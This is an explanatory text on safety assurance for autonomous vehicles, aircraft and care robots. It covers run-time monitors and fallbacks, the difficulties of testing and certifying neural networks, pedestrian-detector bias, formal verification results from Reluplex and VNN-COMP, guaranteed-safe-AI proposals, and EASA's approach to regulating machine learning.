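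A monitor can use a distance sensor to check how far away a wall is, but constraints about people are harder to monitor. A monitor that has to recognise a person or a refusal probably needs a learned component of its own. Simplex depends on the monitor being easier to assure than the function it monitors, but *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that when the decision to switch involves uncertainty, assuring the monitor may be at least as difficult.

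### When stopping isn't safe

The van can brake to a halt and stay there, but an aircraft can't, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a holding circle as the backup set for aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft. A holding circle is safe only while the fuel lasts. If an aircraft has fuel for 30 minutes and needs 20 to reach an airfield and land, it can circle for ten minutes at most. After that, the backup has to be able to land the aircraft, which is much more complex than circling and therefore harder to verify.

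Sometimes no backup works. An aircraft that loses its only engine over a town may have no recoverable state left, in which case the proof provides no guarantee. The coverage rule in F3269 can stop a maker from planning to fly without a recovery function, but engines can still fail. An agent like ETHAN could still choose the least harmful place to land, but it couldn't guarantee that the landing would cause no harm.

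Two backups can also conflict. Suppose an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a virtual fence. Some designs deal with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft climbs and crosses the fence. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but would cost more and take longer to build. If no such manoeuvre exists, someone needs to have ranked the two constraints beforehand.

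### When doing nothing is the violation

Stopping is a poor fallback for a care robot whose user has fallen. A backup that freezes the robot's wheels and arm keeps it from hurting anyone but leaves the user on the floor. The backup therefore has to call for help itself. The recovery region, meaning the states from which the backup can still meet the constraints, has to include time because the call can come too late.

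In the kitchen example, the fall rule allows four minutes and getting the user's assent took two, which leaves at most two for stopping the current task. A robot that needs three minutes to stop fetching ingredients is outside the recovery region whenever it does that task, even if nobody has fallen, so checking after a fall is too late. The designers have to make the task quicker to interrupt, shorten the request for assent, or forbid the task.

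The robot also has no neutral fallback, because a needless call and a missed call both break a rule. Hobbs and colleagues observe that the acceptable mistakes differ between machines. Lift doors can reopen needlessly, because people can usually take the stairs, but Auto GCAS must hardly ever act needlessly. People have to decide how many false calls from the care robot they would accept to avoid one missed fall.

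No monitor can help when the rules conflict, as the original ALMI rules on falls and smoke alarms can. Every action then breaks a rule, so there is no recoverable state to return to.

When a robot fails completely, someone else can still perform its duty. Some monitors check for a regular "heartbeat" signal from each component and treat its absence as a fault. A care company could do the same from outside the home, with a call centre that expects a signal from the robot every minute and telephones the resident when the signals stop. This would work even if the robot's sensors, software and power all failed together. It wouldn't help if the robot was working normally but didn't detect that the resident had fallen.

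## Why do learned components escape the usual methods?

An autonomous system needs a learned component, usually a neural network, to decide whether a shape in a camera picture is a person. The network turns the picture into a score by multiplying and adding, using millions of stored numbers called weights. Training, not an engineer, sets the weights.

In 2019, the engineering standards body SAE International and its European counterpart in aviation, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee on such software. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), assesses whether the standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems are compatible with the way developers build learned components. The European edition, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*, is a gap analysis of how and why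 those standards "cannot be reliably used". Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its concerns, which are easiest to see in the example of a delivery van whose camera system must report people in the road.

### The pictures become the specification

The van's developers might start with the requirement "report every person within 60 metres". They can measure 60 metres, but they can't define "person" in terms of pixels. A person may be sitting in a wheelchair, standing half hidden behind a bin, or wearing a dinosaur costume. So the developers ask annotators to draw boxes around the people in many thousands of pictures, and training adjusts the network's weights until its boxes mostly match. The labelled pictures are the only detailed statement of what "person" means.

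Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe in *Runway Sign Classifier* a camera system they built to find and read airport runway signs. They treat its data sets as high-level software requirements, and they also wrote requirements for the data. The pictures had to include three American airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset.

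Those conditions can combine in 1,296 ways. The table linking pictures to requirements lists 552 pictures, so more than half of the combinations have no picture. The data set includes 48 pictures of snow and 144 taken at dusk, but it could satisfy every written requirement without a picture of snow at dusk.

Using data as the specification also makes it hard to identify errors in the data. If the people labelling the van's pictures never drew boxes around children on scooters, a network that ignores such children still meets its specification. To call that a mistake, the developers need a separate statement of what the van is for, and that statement will again contain the undefined word "person".

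### No weight answers to a requirement

A reviewer of the spoiler software could start from any line of code and find the requirement behind it. A network that detects objects may have tens of millions of weights, and no single weight stands for "wheelchair". A small change to one weight alters the scores for many kinds of pictures. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) concludes that engineers can't readily trace requirements in the usual way for functions such as perception.

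The reviewer also loses a way to find behaviour that nobody asked for. In ordinary software, a line of code with no matching requirement is a warning sign, but in a network no weight has a matching requirement. The van's network might have learned that people are usually upright or on pavements. Either shortcut would fit nearly all the labels but fail on someone who had fallen in the road.

Dmitriev and colleagues tested how much of the standard method still applies to learned components, using the 23 objectives that a level C system must meet in addition to those for level D. They met 14 directly and covered four more by testing the network itself instead of the final code. They could justify the remaining five, including traceability and structural coverage, only by running two dissimilar networks with a monitor that blocks the output when the networks disagree. That design may well make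 the system safer, but agreement between the networks doesn't explain why either one produced its output.

The network that developers test may also differ from the one in the vehicle, because they train it on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one. Agogino and colleagues describe some of the changes, such as pruning unused connections. Small differences can matter near a threshold. Suppose the van reports a person when the score is at least 0.5. If a pedestrian scores 0.502 on the training computer and rounding in the van lowers the score to 0.498, the van doesn't report the pedestrian. The developers therefore have to repeat the tests on the van's own computer.

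### Full coverage from one picture

Structural coverage fails because a network's code contains almost no decisions. The spoiler program took different paths in different situations, so testers could check which paths their tests had missed. A typical network runs the same loop for every picture. It multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds them up, replaces negative sums with zero and passes the results to the next layer. Processing a picture of an empty road therefore runs the same lines of code as processing a picture of a child. The only decision in the loop is whether a sum is negative, and a single picture normally produces both positive and negative sums, so it tests both outcomes.

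*DeepXplore* (2017) tested 15 neural networks, including three for driving, and found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code in all of them. The paper proposed counting covered neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron, one of the network's basic computing units, is covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test. With a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs covered less than 34% of the neurons in every network, and less than 4% in the driving networks.

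Neuron coverage gives testers a target, but the result depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and it reports finding unusual failures after coverage had reached 100%. Covering each neuron separately also reveals little about how neurons act together. One of DeepXplore's networks for reading handwritten digits has 268 neurons. If each can be on or off, there are 2²⁶⁸ possible patterns, or about 5 × 10⁸⁰, although the network can't necessarily produce all of them.

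Researchers have since proposed many other measures, but according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), these often correlate only weakly with the errors that tests find. Choosing inputs about which the network is uncertain tends to work better. Most of the evidence also comes from easy datasets. The survey counted 64 studies that used a standard set of handwritten digits and nine that used a well-known set of driving data.

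### One error in 100,000 frames

Because the network has no requirements to trace or paths to count, developers instead measure how often it is wrong. Agogino and colleagues warn that these measurements don't readily relate to safety objectives.

Suppose the van's network gets one frame in 100,000 wrong, which would be remarkably good. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, it would get a frame wrong about every three hours. Aviation allows a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion hours, so the network appears to fall far short of that standard.

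But one missed frame lasts a tenth of a second and probably does no harm. Suppose the danger arises only when three frames in a row are wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that any given three frames are all wrong is (10⁻⁵)³, or 10⁻¹⁵. Multiplying by the 36,000 frames in an hour gives 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ an hour, which is well below the aviation limit.

Errors in video aren't independent, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene. If the network misses a man crouching beside a parked car, it will probably miss him again a tenth of a second later. Suppose errors instead come in runs of 50 frames, or five seconds:

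| | Independent errors | Errors in runs of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong frames per hour | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Separate incidents per hour | 0.36 | 0.0072 |
| Average time between incidents | About 3 hours | About 139 hours |
| Incidents per hour with at least three wrong frames in a row | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0072 |

The runs make incidents 50 times rarer, which favours the network. They also make every incident long enough to be dangerous, so dangerous incidents are 200 million times more frequent than in the independent calculation. At 50 km/h, the van travels about 70 metres in five seconds. The average error rate is the same in both columns, so the developers can't use it to determine which of these vans they have built.

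Testing also becomes harder. By the 3/*T* rule for failure-free tests, 300,000 independent frames without an error would support a claim of at most one error in 100,000 frames. That many frames is just over eight hours of video, but if each run of 50 frames counts as a single observation, the developers need about 417 hours. Even that may be too little if errors depend on the type of street or coat, because another hour in the same street adds almost no new evidence.

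Similarly, two networks running side by side may make the same mistakes if they share data, so Dmitriev and colleagues made the training pictures for their two networks with different flight simulators. Their monitor had to tolerate some disagreement for the system to be available more than 95% of the time. They set it to accept two boxes around a sign if the overlap was at least 32% of the total area the boxes covered. A stricter monitor would block more errors but leave the pilot without information more often.

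### When the streets change

A test score also depends on the mix of pictures in the test. Suppose the van's developers test mostly by day, and the owner later moves the van to evening deliveries:

| | Miss rate | Share of people in the test | Share of people met in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 95% | 20% |
| Night | 10% | 5% | 80% |
| Overall miss rate | | About 0.6% | About 8% |

The network hasn't changed, but the share of people it misses is now about 13 times as large. The developers could have foreseen this failure by publishing separate figures for day and night. Separate figures don't help when a condition is missing from the test altogether. If no test picture shows snow, a network that misses everybody in snow can still score 99.4%.

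Agogino and colleagues explain that any such score assumes the test pictures are independent of the training pictures and come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of situations. Developers use the test pictures as a substitute for the situations the machine will meet. If the mix is different in use, engineers call this a distribution shift. Agogino and colleagues describe such shifts as common, because conditions in use are rarely identical to those during development, and say that performance is then typically worse.

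A stated operational design domain helps with shifts that people can name, such as snow. It helps less with shifts that nobody thinks to list, such as a new fashion in raincoats or a repainted runway. The network's output may not reveal these shifts either, because the network may assign a high score even to a scene unlike anything in its training.

### Whom the camera misses

These errors have moral consequences, because even a top-ranked rule such as "do not hit anyone" protects only the people whom the machine detects.

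The errors also affect some groups more than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight leading pedestrian detectors on four data sets. The miss rate was 20.14% higher for children than for adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. An earlier study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found that 82% of the methods it compared missed children more often, including all 24 of the best performers, so better overall scores had evidently not removed the problem.

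An overall score can hide such a gap. If the van fails to detect 2% of adults and 10% of children in a test where 95% of the pedestrians are adults and 5% are children, its overall miss rate is 2.4%. It would pass a requirement to miss fewer than 3% of pedestrians.

The 2019 study suggests several causes. Children are a minority of the population and are in school for much of the day, so random street pictures contain few of them. They also run, play and bend down more than adults do, and they are smaller. Both studies point to size as a likely factor, since detectors have more trouble with people who take up little of the picture.

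A pedestrian's height alone can determine whether a vehicle stops in time. Suppose the network detects an adult 1.7 metres tall from 60 metres away. A child 1.1 metres tall looks equally tall to the camera at about 39 metres. A van travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, so it would stop 20 metres short of the adult but hit the child.

Even if optics explains this, the developers chose the van's speed, and at 15 m/s it stops within 22.5 metres, in time for both. If the cause is the data instead, driving slowly only compensates for the problem, and the developers need more pictures of children. Separating the causes requires a purpose-built test, so *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares groups of pedestrians while controlling for their size in the picture. It also notes earlier findings that detectors miss people with darker skin more often, which differences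 in height can't explain.

A separate requirement for each group would at least make the unfairness visible. An outsider with enough pictures of children can test a requirement such as "Miss no more than 2% of children at the distance the van needs to stop."

### Harm without a fault

Suppose the van hits a child in a dinosaur costume. Investigators find a clean lens, a working computer and code that exactly matches the trained network. The car industry's main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, doesn't cover this case because it deals with malfunctions, and nothing here has broken.

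The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448 in 2022 to address harm from a system that works as its makers built it, but whose specification or performance isn't good enough for the situation. The standard also covers misuse that the makers could reasonably foresee. Engineers call this subject "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, such as a costume, low sun or headlights reflected in a wet road. They sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For a known hazard, they can improve the detector, add a different kind of sensor, or keep the van off the road in those conditions. They search for unknown hazards by driving, running simulations and collecting reports after the van goes on sale. They continue until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

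Nobody can count the unknown hazards. If a month of test driving in a van turns up ten new triggering conditions, the search could be almost finished or only just starting. A month that turns up none is better evidence that few remain, but only in the places where the van drove.

ISO 21448 covers more than learned components, and ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 with guidance specifically for AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it have to derive the learned component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and manage the data set through its own life cycle, from requirements and collection to checking and maintenance. They also have to analyse the causes of wrong outputs and support their safety argument with evidence that they keep current after the sale. A shortage of pictures of children in the data set then counts as a safety problem that someone has to address. But ISO/PAS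 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which is less settled than a full ISO standard, and it doesn't specify how many children a detector may miss.

### When the component is a language model

A person detector performs one task, but developers are now also building robots around more general models. These include large language models and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. A care robot with such a model might fetch "the blue cup by the sink" even though nobody had programmed it to recognise cups.

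The model's possible inputs are far harder to list than runway signs. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ different ten-word instructions. Most are nonsense, but the robot may hear some of the nonsense too, and any instruction can come with any camera picture. The model also has no declared domain, because its appeal is that it can handle requests nobody listed. A robot maker that buys the model from another company usually can't inspect all the training data, so the data set can't serve as a specification either.

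Aviation's standards work has so far covered only simpler components. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the joint committee's draft standard, limits the standard's first issue to models that don't change in use and are trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. Large language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text. Developers often train them further by reinforcement learning, which the committee left for a second issue.

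Some learned components can give different results when a test is repeated. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that certification assumes the same input always produces the same output, and that neural networks break this assumption. The argument fits language models better than the van's detector, because developers usually have language models choose among likely words partly at random. A robot using one could pass a test and later fail the same test with no change to its software. The argument goes too far for the detector, which should give the same picture the same score each time once its weights are fixed. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the outputs of such systems are neither random nor unpredictable.

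Coverage isn't a reliable way to find errors either. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) tested several neuron coverage measures on language models. If the measures were good at revealing errors, inputs that make a model fail should add more coverage than inputs that merely contain noise. The difference was only 0.32%, so most of the added coverage came from the inputs being new. The measures were better at tracking how diverse the inputs were, which they did in 26 of 33 configurations. Changing the order of the tests also changed the results of some measures. The models included older ones such as GPT-2, but larger models have more neurons, so measuring their coverage would take more computation.

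Developers can make the problem smaller by giving the model a narrower job. For the fall rule, a language model might only have to sort what the user says into "assents", "refuses" or "unclear". The user can still say anything, including "don't fuss" or "not now, love", but the model can give only three answers, few enough for a model checker to try each one. A vision-language-action model that drives the arm directly has no such short list of outputs. Developers could restrict it to 30 approved commands and test those thoroughly, but they would lose much of the flexibility they chose it for.

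### Drivers don't have a specification either

Defenders of learned components reply that society already licenses human drivers without a specification. Nobody can write down how a driver recognises a pedestrian, and no examiner traces that ability to particular brain cells. A candidate drives for less than an hour and gets a licence if the examiner is satisfied. It seems unfair to demand more of a network that may see better than a person does.

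The reply is effective against anyone who would reject every component that lacks a full specification. Aviation depends on pilots, who couldn't pass a traceability review, and manages their mistakes with training, checklists and a second pilot.

It works less well as a defence of a short test, because examiners take many human abilities for granted. Someone who brakes for an adult in sunshine will almost certainly recognise a child in snow, so the examiner doesn't need to repeat the test in snow. The pedestrian studies show that we can't assume even the step from adults to children for detectors, which can be good at finding adults and noticeably worse at finding children. A driver who can't make out a shape ahead will also usually slow down, whereas a network may classify the road as empty with high confidence.

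A driver with poor night vision endangers the people near one car, but if a manufacturer installs the same network in 100,000 vans, they all have the same blind spot at once. The manufacturer can also correct all of them with one update, and can first test that update on millions of recorded scenes, far more than a human driver could be tested on.

A licence also makes the driver answerable for what happens on the road. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA warns against personifying AI because accountability must rest with the people who design and develop the system. A court can take away a careless driver's licence, but for the van's driving it has to hold accountable the company that chose the pictures, the threshold and the speed.

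## What can be proved about a neural network?

Each test of the van's person detector checks one picture. But the trained detector is a fixed formula, so a computer can calculate limits on its output for infinitely many inputs at once.

Most proofs about neural networks concern one of two properties. An input-output rule covers a whole region of inputs, such as "if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn". Local robustness covers the neighbourhood of one input. A network is locally robust at *x* if no change of up to *ε* in each number alters its answer:

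```
if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,  then  answer(x′) = answer(x)
```

For a picture, each *xᵢ* is the brightness of one pixel in one colour. A small picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such numbers. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible pictures, far too many to test.

Robustness is popular with researchers partly because it needs no definition of "person", which nobody can write in terms of pixels. Proving it only involves comparing the network's outputs with each other. But if the detector misses a child in the original picture, a proof of robustness guarantees that it also misses the child in every nearby picture.

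### A proof by hand

The main technique is bound propagation, which starts with the range of the inputs and works out the range of each later value. It works on this tiny network, where ReLU(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise:

```
y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)
```

Suppose *x* ranges from 0 to 1, and the engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.6. With plain intervals, ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(*x* − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the smallest second term from the largest first term gives an upper bound of 1 on *y*. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it combines *x* = 1 in the first term with an *x* of 0.5 or less in the second.

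The engineers can instead split the range at 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on, and keep *x* as a symbol:

```
x from 0 to 0.5:   y = x − 0 = x,  so y ≤ 0.5
x from 0.5 to 1:   y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5
```

This proves that *y* never exceeds 0.5. Splitting alone is not enough, because plain intervals on the upper half still give a bound of 1.

A larger network may need a split for every neuron that could be on or off. With *n* such neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, so 300 neurons could give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof turns a standard kind of logic puzzle into a network, so a fast method for networks would also solve all those puzzles quickly.

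Cutting the inputs into small pieces has a similar drawback, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In the example, plain intervals work on pieces 0.1 wide, because the bound on each piece is then at most 0.6. But ten pieces per input make 100,000 boxes for five inputs and 10³⁰⁷² for 3,072 inputs.

Tools can avoid many of these splits by replacing the bend in a ReLU with a straight line. Since ReLU(*z*) is never less than *z*, the example satisfies *y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5 without any split. Using ReLU(*z*) ≥ 0 instead is equally valid but gives a bound of 1 again, so the choice of line matters. The best tools search for good lines and split only when the bounds are still too loose.

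### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The first well-known success in verifying neural networks was on prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An earlier design kept its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified avionics. The developers tried replacing the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each had 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the "intruder") and the speeds of both. Each network scored five pieces of advice, which were "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

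Because the inputs were physical quantities, people could write rules about them. Katz and colleagues checked ten, including these:

| Rule | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
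| If the intruder is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks each | 11 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | No answer for the one network checked | Timed out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", advise that again or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the one network checked | 11 hours |

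The last violation confirmed a fault that simulations had also found, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of the second rule arose because the networks tended to repeat their previous advice, which could make "clear of conflict" score worst even when the intruder was far away. The researchers decided this behavior was acceptable, so the proof tool had exposed a problem with the rule rather than the networks.

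Larger regions around an input took much longer to check. At one of five inputs, Katz and colleagues proved in six seconds that the network was robust to changes of up to 0.01, but they needed four hours to prove it for changes of up to 0.1. At another input, they found a change of no more than 0.05 that altered the network's advice.

These results concern the advice, not whether aircraft that follow it will avoid each other. The tool also rounded its calculations to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that its safeguards against large rounding errors did not guarantee a correct proof.

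### What the tools can solve now

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, for 13 tools. For each problem, a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit.

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including the five that Reluplex had failed to answer, within a limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them, although better hardware probably explains some of the gain. Its results on other networks were more mixed:

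| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

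α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of them involved the tiny sentence classifiers, and without those the share falls to 91%. The researchers who proposed the problems also filtered some sets by difficulty, so neither figure estimates how often a tool would succeed on a company's own network.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer problems allow every pixel to change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

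The sentence classifiers show how a property can miss what people care about. One recognises questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the property covers every point in a box around several rewordings of one question. A counterexample is therefore a list of 30 numbers, which may not match any sentence a person could write. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

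Developers can train networks so that their robustness is easier to prove, but this may reduce accuracy. The competition used two networks of the same design, trained to classify small colour pictures. The network used for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. For the network used for changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the scale, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A van that misclassified over 40% of ordinary pictures would be useless, however good the proofs about the rest.

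### Checking the checkers

The verification tools make mistakes too. The competition lists incorrect answers, or violations claimed without a valid counterexample, for eight of the 13 tools. The worst tool had 955, which its developer blamed on a late bug in how the tool wrote out counterexamples. The winning tool had one, on a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples from the usual searches.

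Some verifier errors may go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner reported only 123. The people who built that set had removed most of the problems with counterexamples that a standard attack could find, so they warn that it may not reveal faulty verifiers. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT got full marks, as would a program that always answered "proved". ACT's proofs may still all be correct.

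One solution is for each tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. They would be particularly useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second and was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Vibecheck had no recorded errors in the competition, but a checkable proof would let people verify its results without trusting AI-written code.

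Even when a proof is correct, rounding in the on-board computer can also push the output past the proved limit. If the limit is 0.6, engineers can leave a margin by proving *y* ≤ 0.599, but they then have to show that rounding can't add more than 0.001. The organisers now classify counterexamples separately if they work only within a tolerance of 0.0001, because earlier rules could accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same problem.

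### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

A proof about a whole system has to cover the loop between the network and its surroundings. On a taxiing aircraft, a network uses a camera picture to choose a steering command, and the aircraft's movement then changes the next picture. Engineers have equations for the movement and tools for analyzing the network, but Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) point out in *NNLander-VeriF* that no mathematical model links the aircraft's position to the picture.

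*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) describes a way round this, in which a second neural network stands in for the camera. The method has four steps:

1. Train the second network, the generator, to draw the runway as the camera would show it. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent other variation in the pictures.
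2. Connect the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs, whereas the controller alone has 128 pixels.
3. Divide the possible positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, use a verification tool to find the range of steering commands for every picture the generator could draw there.
4. Use the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

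If the generator can produce every relevant image and no cell off the runway is reachable, the aircraft stays on the runway. The researchers used the method to verify the behaviour of the whole loop. This was an advance because earlier work had only searched for sequences of image noise that would steer an aircraft off the runway, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

The grid also adds error, because the analysis counts a whole cell as reachable even if the aircraft could touch only its corner. If the cells were 10 centimetres wide and this added one cell on each side at every step, then after 50 steps the analysis would overstate how far the aircraft could drift by 5 metres on each side. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces this error by treating several steps as one larger network, so that the analysis rounds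 up to whole cells less often.

That paper also lists the simplifications behind the original proof. The researchers shrank colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, which cut 216,000 numbers to 128. An aircraft could do the same on board, so this needn't weaken the proof, though such a coarse picture could easily hide a person on the runway. The other simplification is harder to justify. The generator, which imitates a camera, was difficult to analyse, so the researchers replaced it with a smaller network that imitated it. The proof therefore covers the smaller network rather than the original generator.

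The calculations have since become much easier. A version of the taxiing network was in the 2026 competition, and nine of the 13 tools got full marks on it. The pictures are still the main uncertainty. If the training pictures showed only a dry runway, the generator probably can't draw snow, and the proof doesn't cover it. Santa Cruz and Shoukry use the camera's geometry instead of a learned generator to calculate where the runway should appear in the picture. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but the geometry doesn't predict glare or tyre marks.

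*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests generated pictures against others kept out of training by giving both to the aircraft's perception network and comparing its position estimates with the true position. The researchers plot the median and the middle half of the estimates. This is useful for testing typical pictures, but the proof depends on the worst ones, which the middle half leaves out. They test a model of emergency braking in the same way, and describe that problem as still open.

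### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of proof to much more capable AI. They set out the proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and it has three parts:

- **A world model** describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

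The taxiing study has all three on a small scale. Its world model consists of the generator and the equations of motion, and its specification is that the aircraft stays on the runway. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide such guarantees before anyone relies on their systems. Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and they think AI that could do as much harm should meet standards at least as high.

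Critics object that nobody can supply the world model or the specification for an open setting such as a home or a city street. The taxiing world model had to track only two facts about the aircraft, and researchers are still testing whether its pictures are good enough. A care robot's world model would have to predict how a resident responds to help. Its specification would have to define respect for autonomy, which the fall rule represents only with a rough proxy.

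Better verifiers don't answer this objection, as a simple inequality shows:

```
P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong)
```

Suppose a proof puts the first term at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters. The guarantee is then only about one in 1,000, and lowering the first term to one in a billion would barely improve it.

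Supporters can reply that a world model needn't be exact if it allows for a range of possibilities, as the 2026 work on taxiing and braking does. Allowing for a range makes the model more likely to be right, but it also makes it harder to prove anything with the model. A world model in which the resident might do anything is correct but too loose to be useful, like the interval bound of 1 in the small example.

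Another reply is to check the world model during operation. If the camera shows something the model ruled out, a run-time monitor can hand control to a simple backup controller. This helps if the mismatch appears before the harm does. It doesn't help with a faulty specification, because the robot may do something its owner would hate even when events match the model's predictions.

The proposal is strongest where engineers already have good equations and agreed limits. For example, the 2026 competition included networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The properties concern physical limits, such as how much power a line can carry. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems, proving 62 and finding counterexamples to six. However, the people who set the problems note that their variations in demand don't exactly match physical laws.

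Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that AI with such guarantees could remain competitive with AI that lacks them. The image classifiers cast doubt on this, since they lost a lot of accuracy as the provable region grew. A grid operator might accept a somewhat worse prediction for a proof that no line will overload. A company selling a general household assistant would find that trade harder to accept, because customers would notice the tasks the assistant could no longer do.

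## How are regulators approving machine learning in aircraft?

Proofs about neural networks still cover only small networks or narrow properties, but companies want to put networks in cockpits now, so aviation regulators have to decide what other evidence they will accept. Europe's regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), started by writing general guidance, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, compared the two approaches in 2025.

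### Europe's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how much people leave to them. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. A blog post on the agency's latest guidance, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), explains how EASA subdivides them. The examples here are illustrative:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | Cleans up sensor data that no user sees directly |
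| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Marks other aircraft on a display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggests a cruising altitude |
| 2A | Acts to help a person reach their goal, and the person can override it | Taxis along a route that the pilot selected |
| 2B | Shares a goal with a person and works with them as a teammate | Divides the work of an emergency with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority, and calls a person if it needs help | Flies a cargo drone and alerts a controller to trouble |
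| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Flies the drone and deals with the trouble alone |

EASA's AI level describes who is in charge, but it doesn't measure how much damage a mistake could do. A Level 1 display that leaves out a mountain could kill everyone on board, so it can be more dangerous than a Level 3 drone over open sea, which may endanger nobody. EASA therefore also gives each system a design assurance level, and uses both levels to decide how much evidence to require.

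### From a V to a W

EASA's main addition to the usual methods is learning assurance. This means planned actions to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the learned component performs well enough, including on inputs it was not trained on.

The V-model has no obvious place for this work, because developers don't refine a network's requirements into code. EASA adds a second V, which turns the diagram into a W. Developers first go down from requirements to data and training, then up to a verified model. That model exists only on a development computer, so they go down again to build it into the avionics, and up again to test the complete system.

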